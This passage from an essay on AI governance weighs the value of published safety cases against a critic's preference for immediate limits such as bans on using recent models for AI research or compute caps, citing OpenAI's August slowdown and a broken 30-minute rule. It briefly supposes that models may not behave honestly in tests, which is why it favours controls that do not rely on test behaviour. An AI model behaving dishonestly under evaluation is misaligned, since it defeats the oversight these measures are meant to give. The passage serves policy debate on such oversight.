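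The two views concern different uses of a safety case, so they conflict less than they seem to. Westover accepts that risk assessment matters but objects to treating a safety case as permission to proceed. He is probably right about models that could cause a catastrophe, since no safety case published so far supports anything close to the necessary confidence. A written list of assumptions still helps in deciding when to stop. It lets staff recognize a failure and lets outsiders compare what the company promised with what it did. The September shutdown is recognizable as a broken commitment only because OpenAI had published the 30-minute rule in August.

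There is some evidence that written conditions affect decisions before harm occurs. OpenAI slowed its development in August, citing the Hugging Face incident and preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the highest level of cyber capability in the company's safety framework. The company had set that threshold in advance and took the evidence seriously before it was conclusive. But because OpenAI cited both reasons, nobody can tell whether the threshold alone would have led it to slow down.

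Westover also objects that a rule based on dangerous deployments takes effect too late, does not address the risk that someone steals a company's research, and gives the company a reason to avoid tests in which its model might behave badly. He prefers limits that apply immediately, such as a ban on using models less than six months old for AI research, or a cap on the computing power that companies use for it. These limits apply whether or not a model behaves honestly in tests. Their drawbacks include delayed benefits, the chance that a rival might continue, and the need for someone to enforce them. A company subject to such a limit would still need to state its assumptions about the models it already runs.
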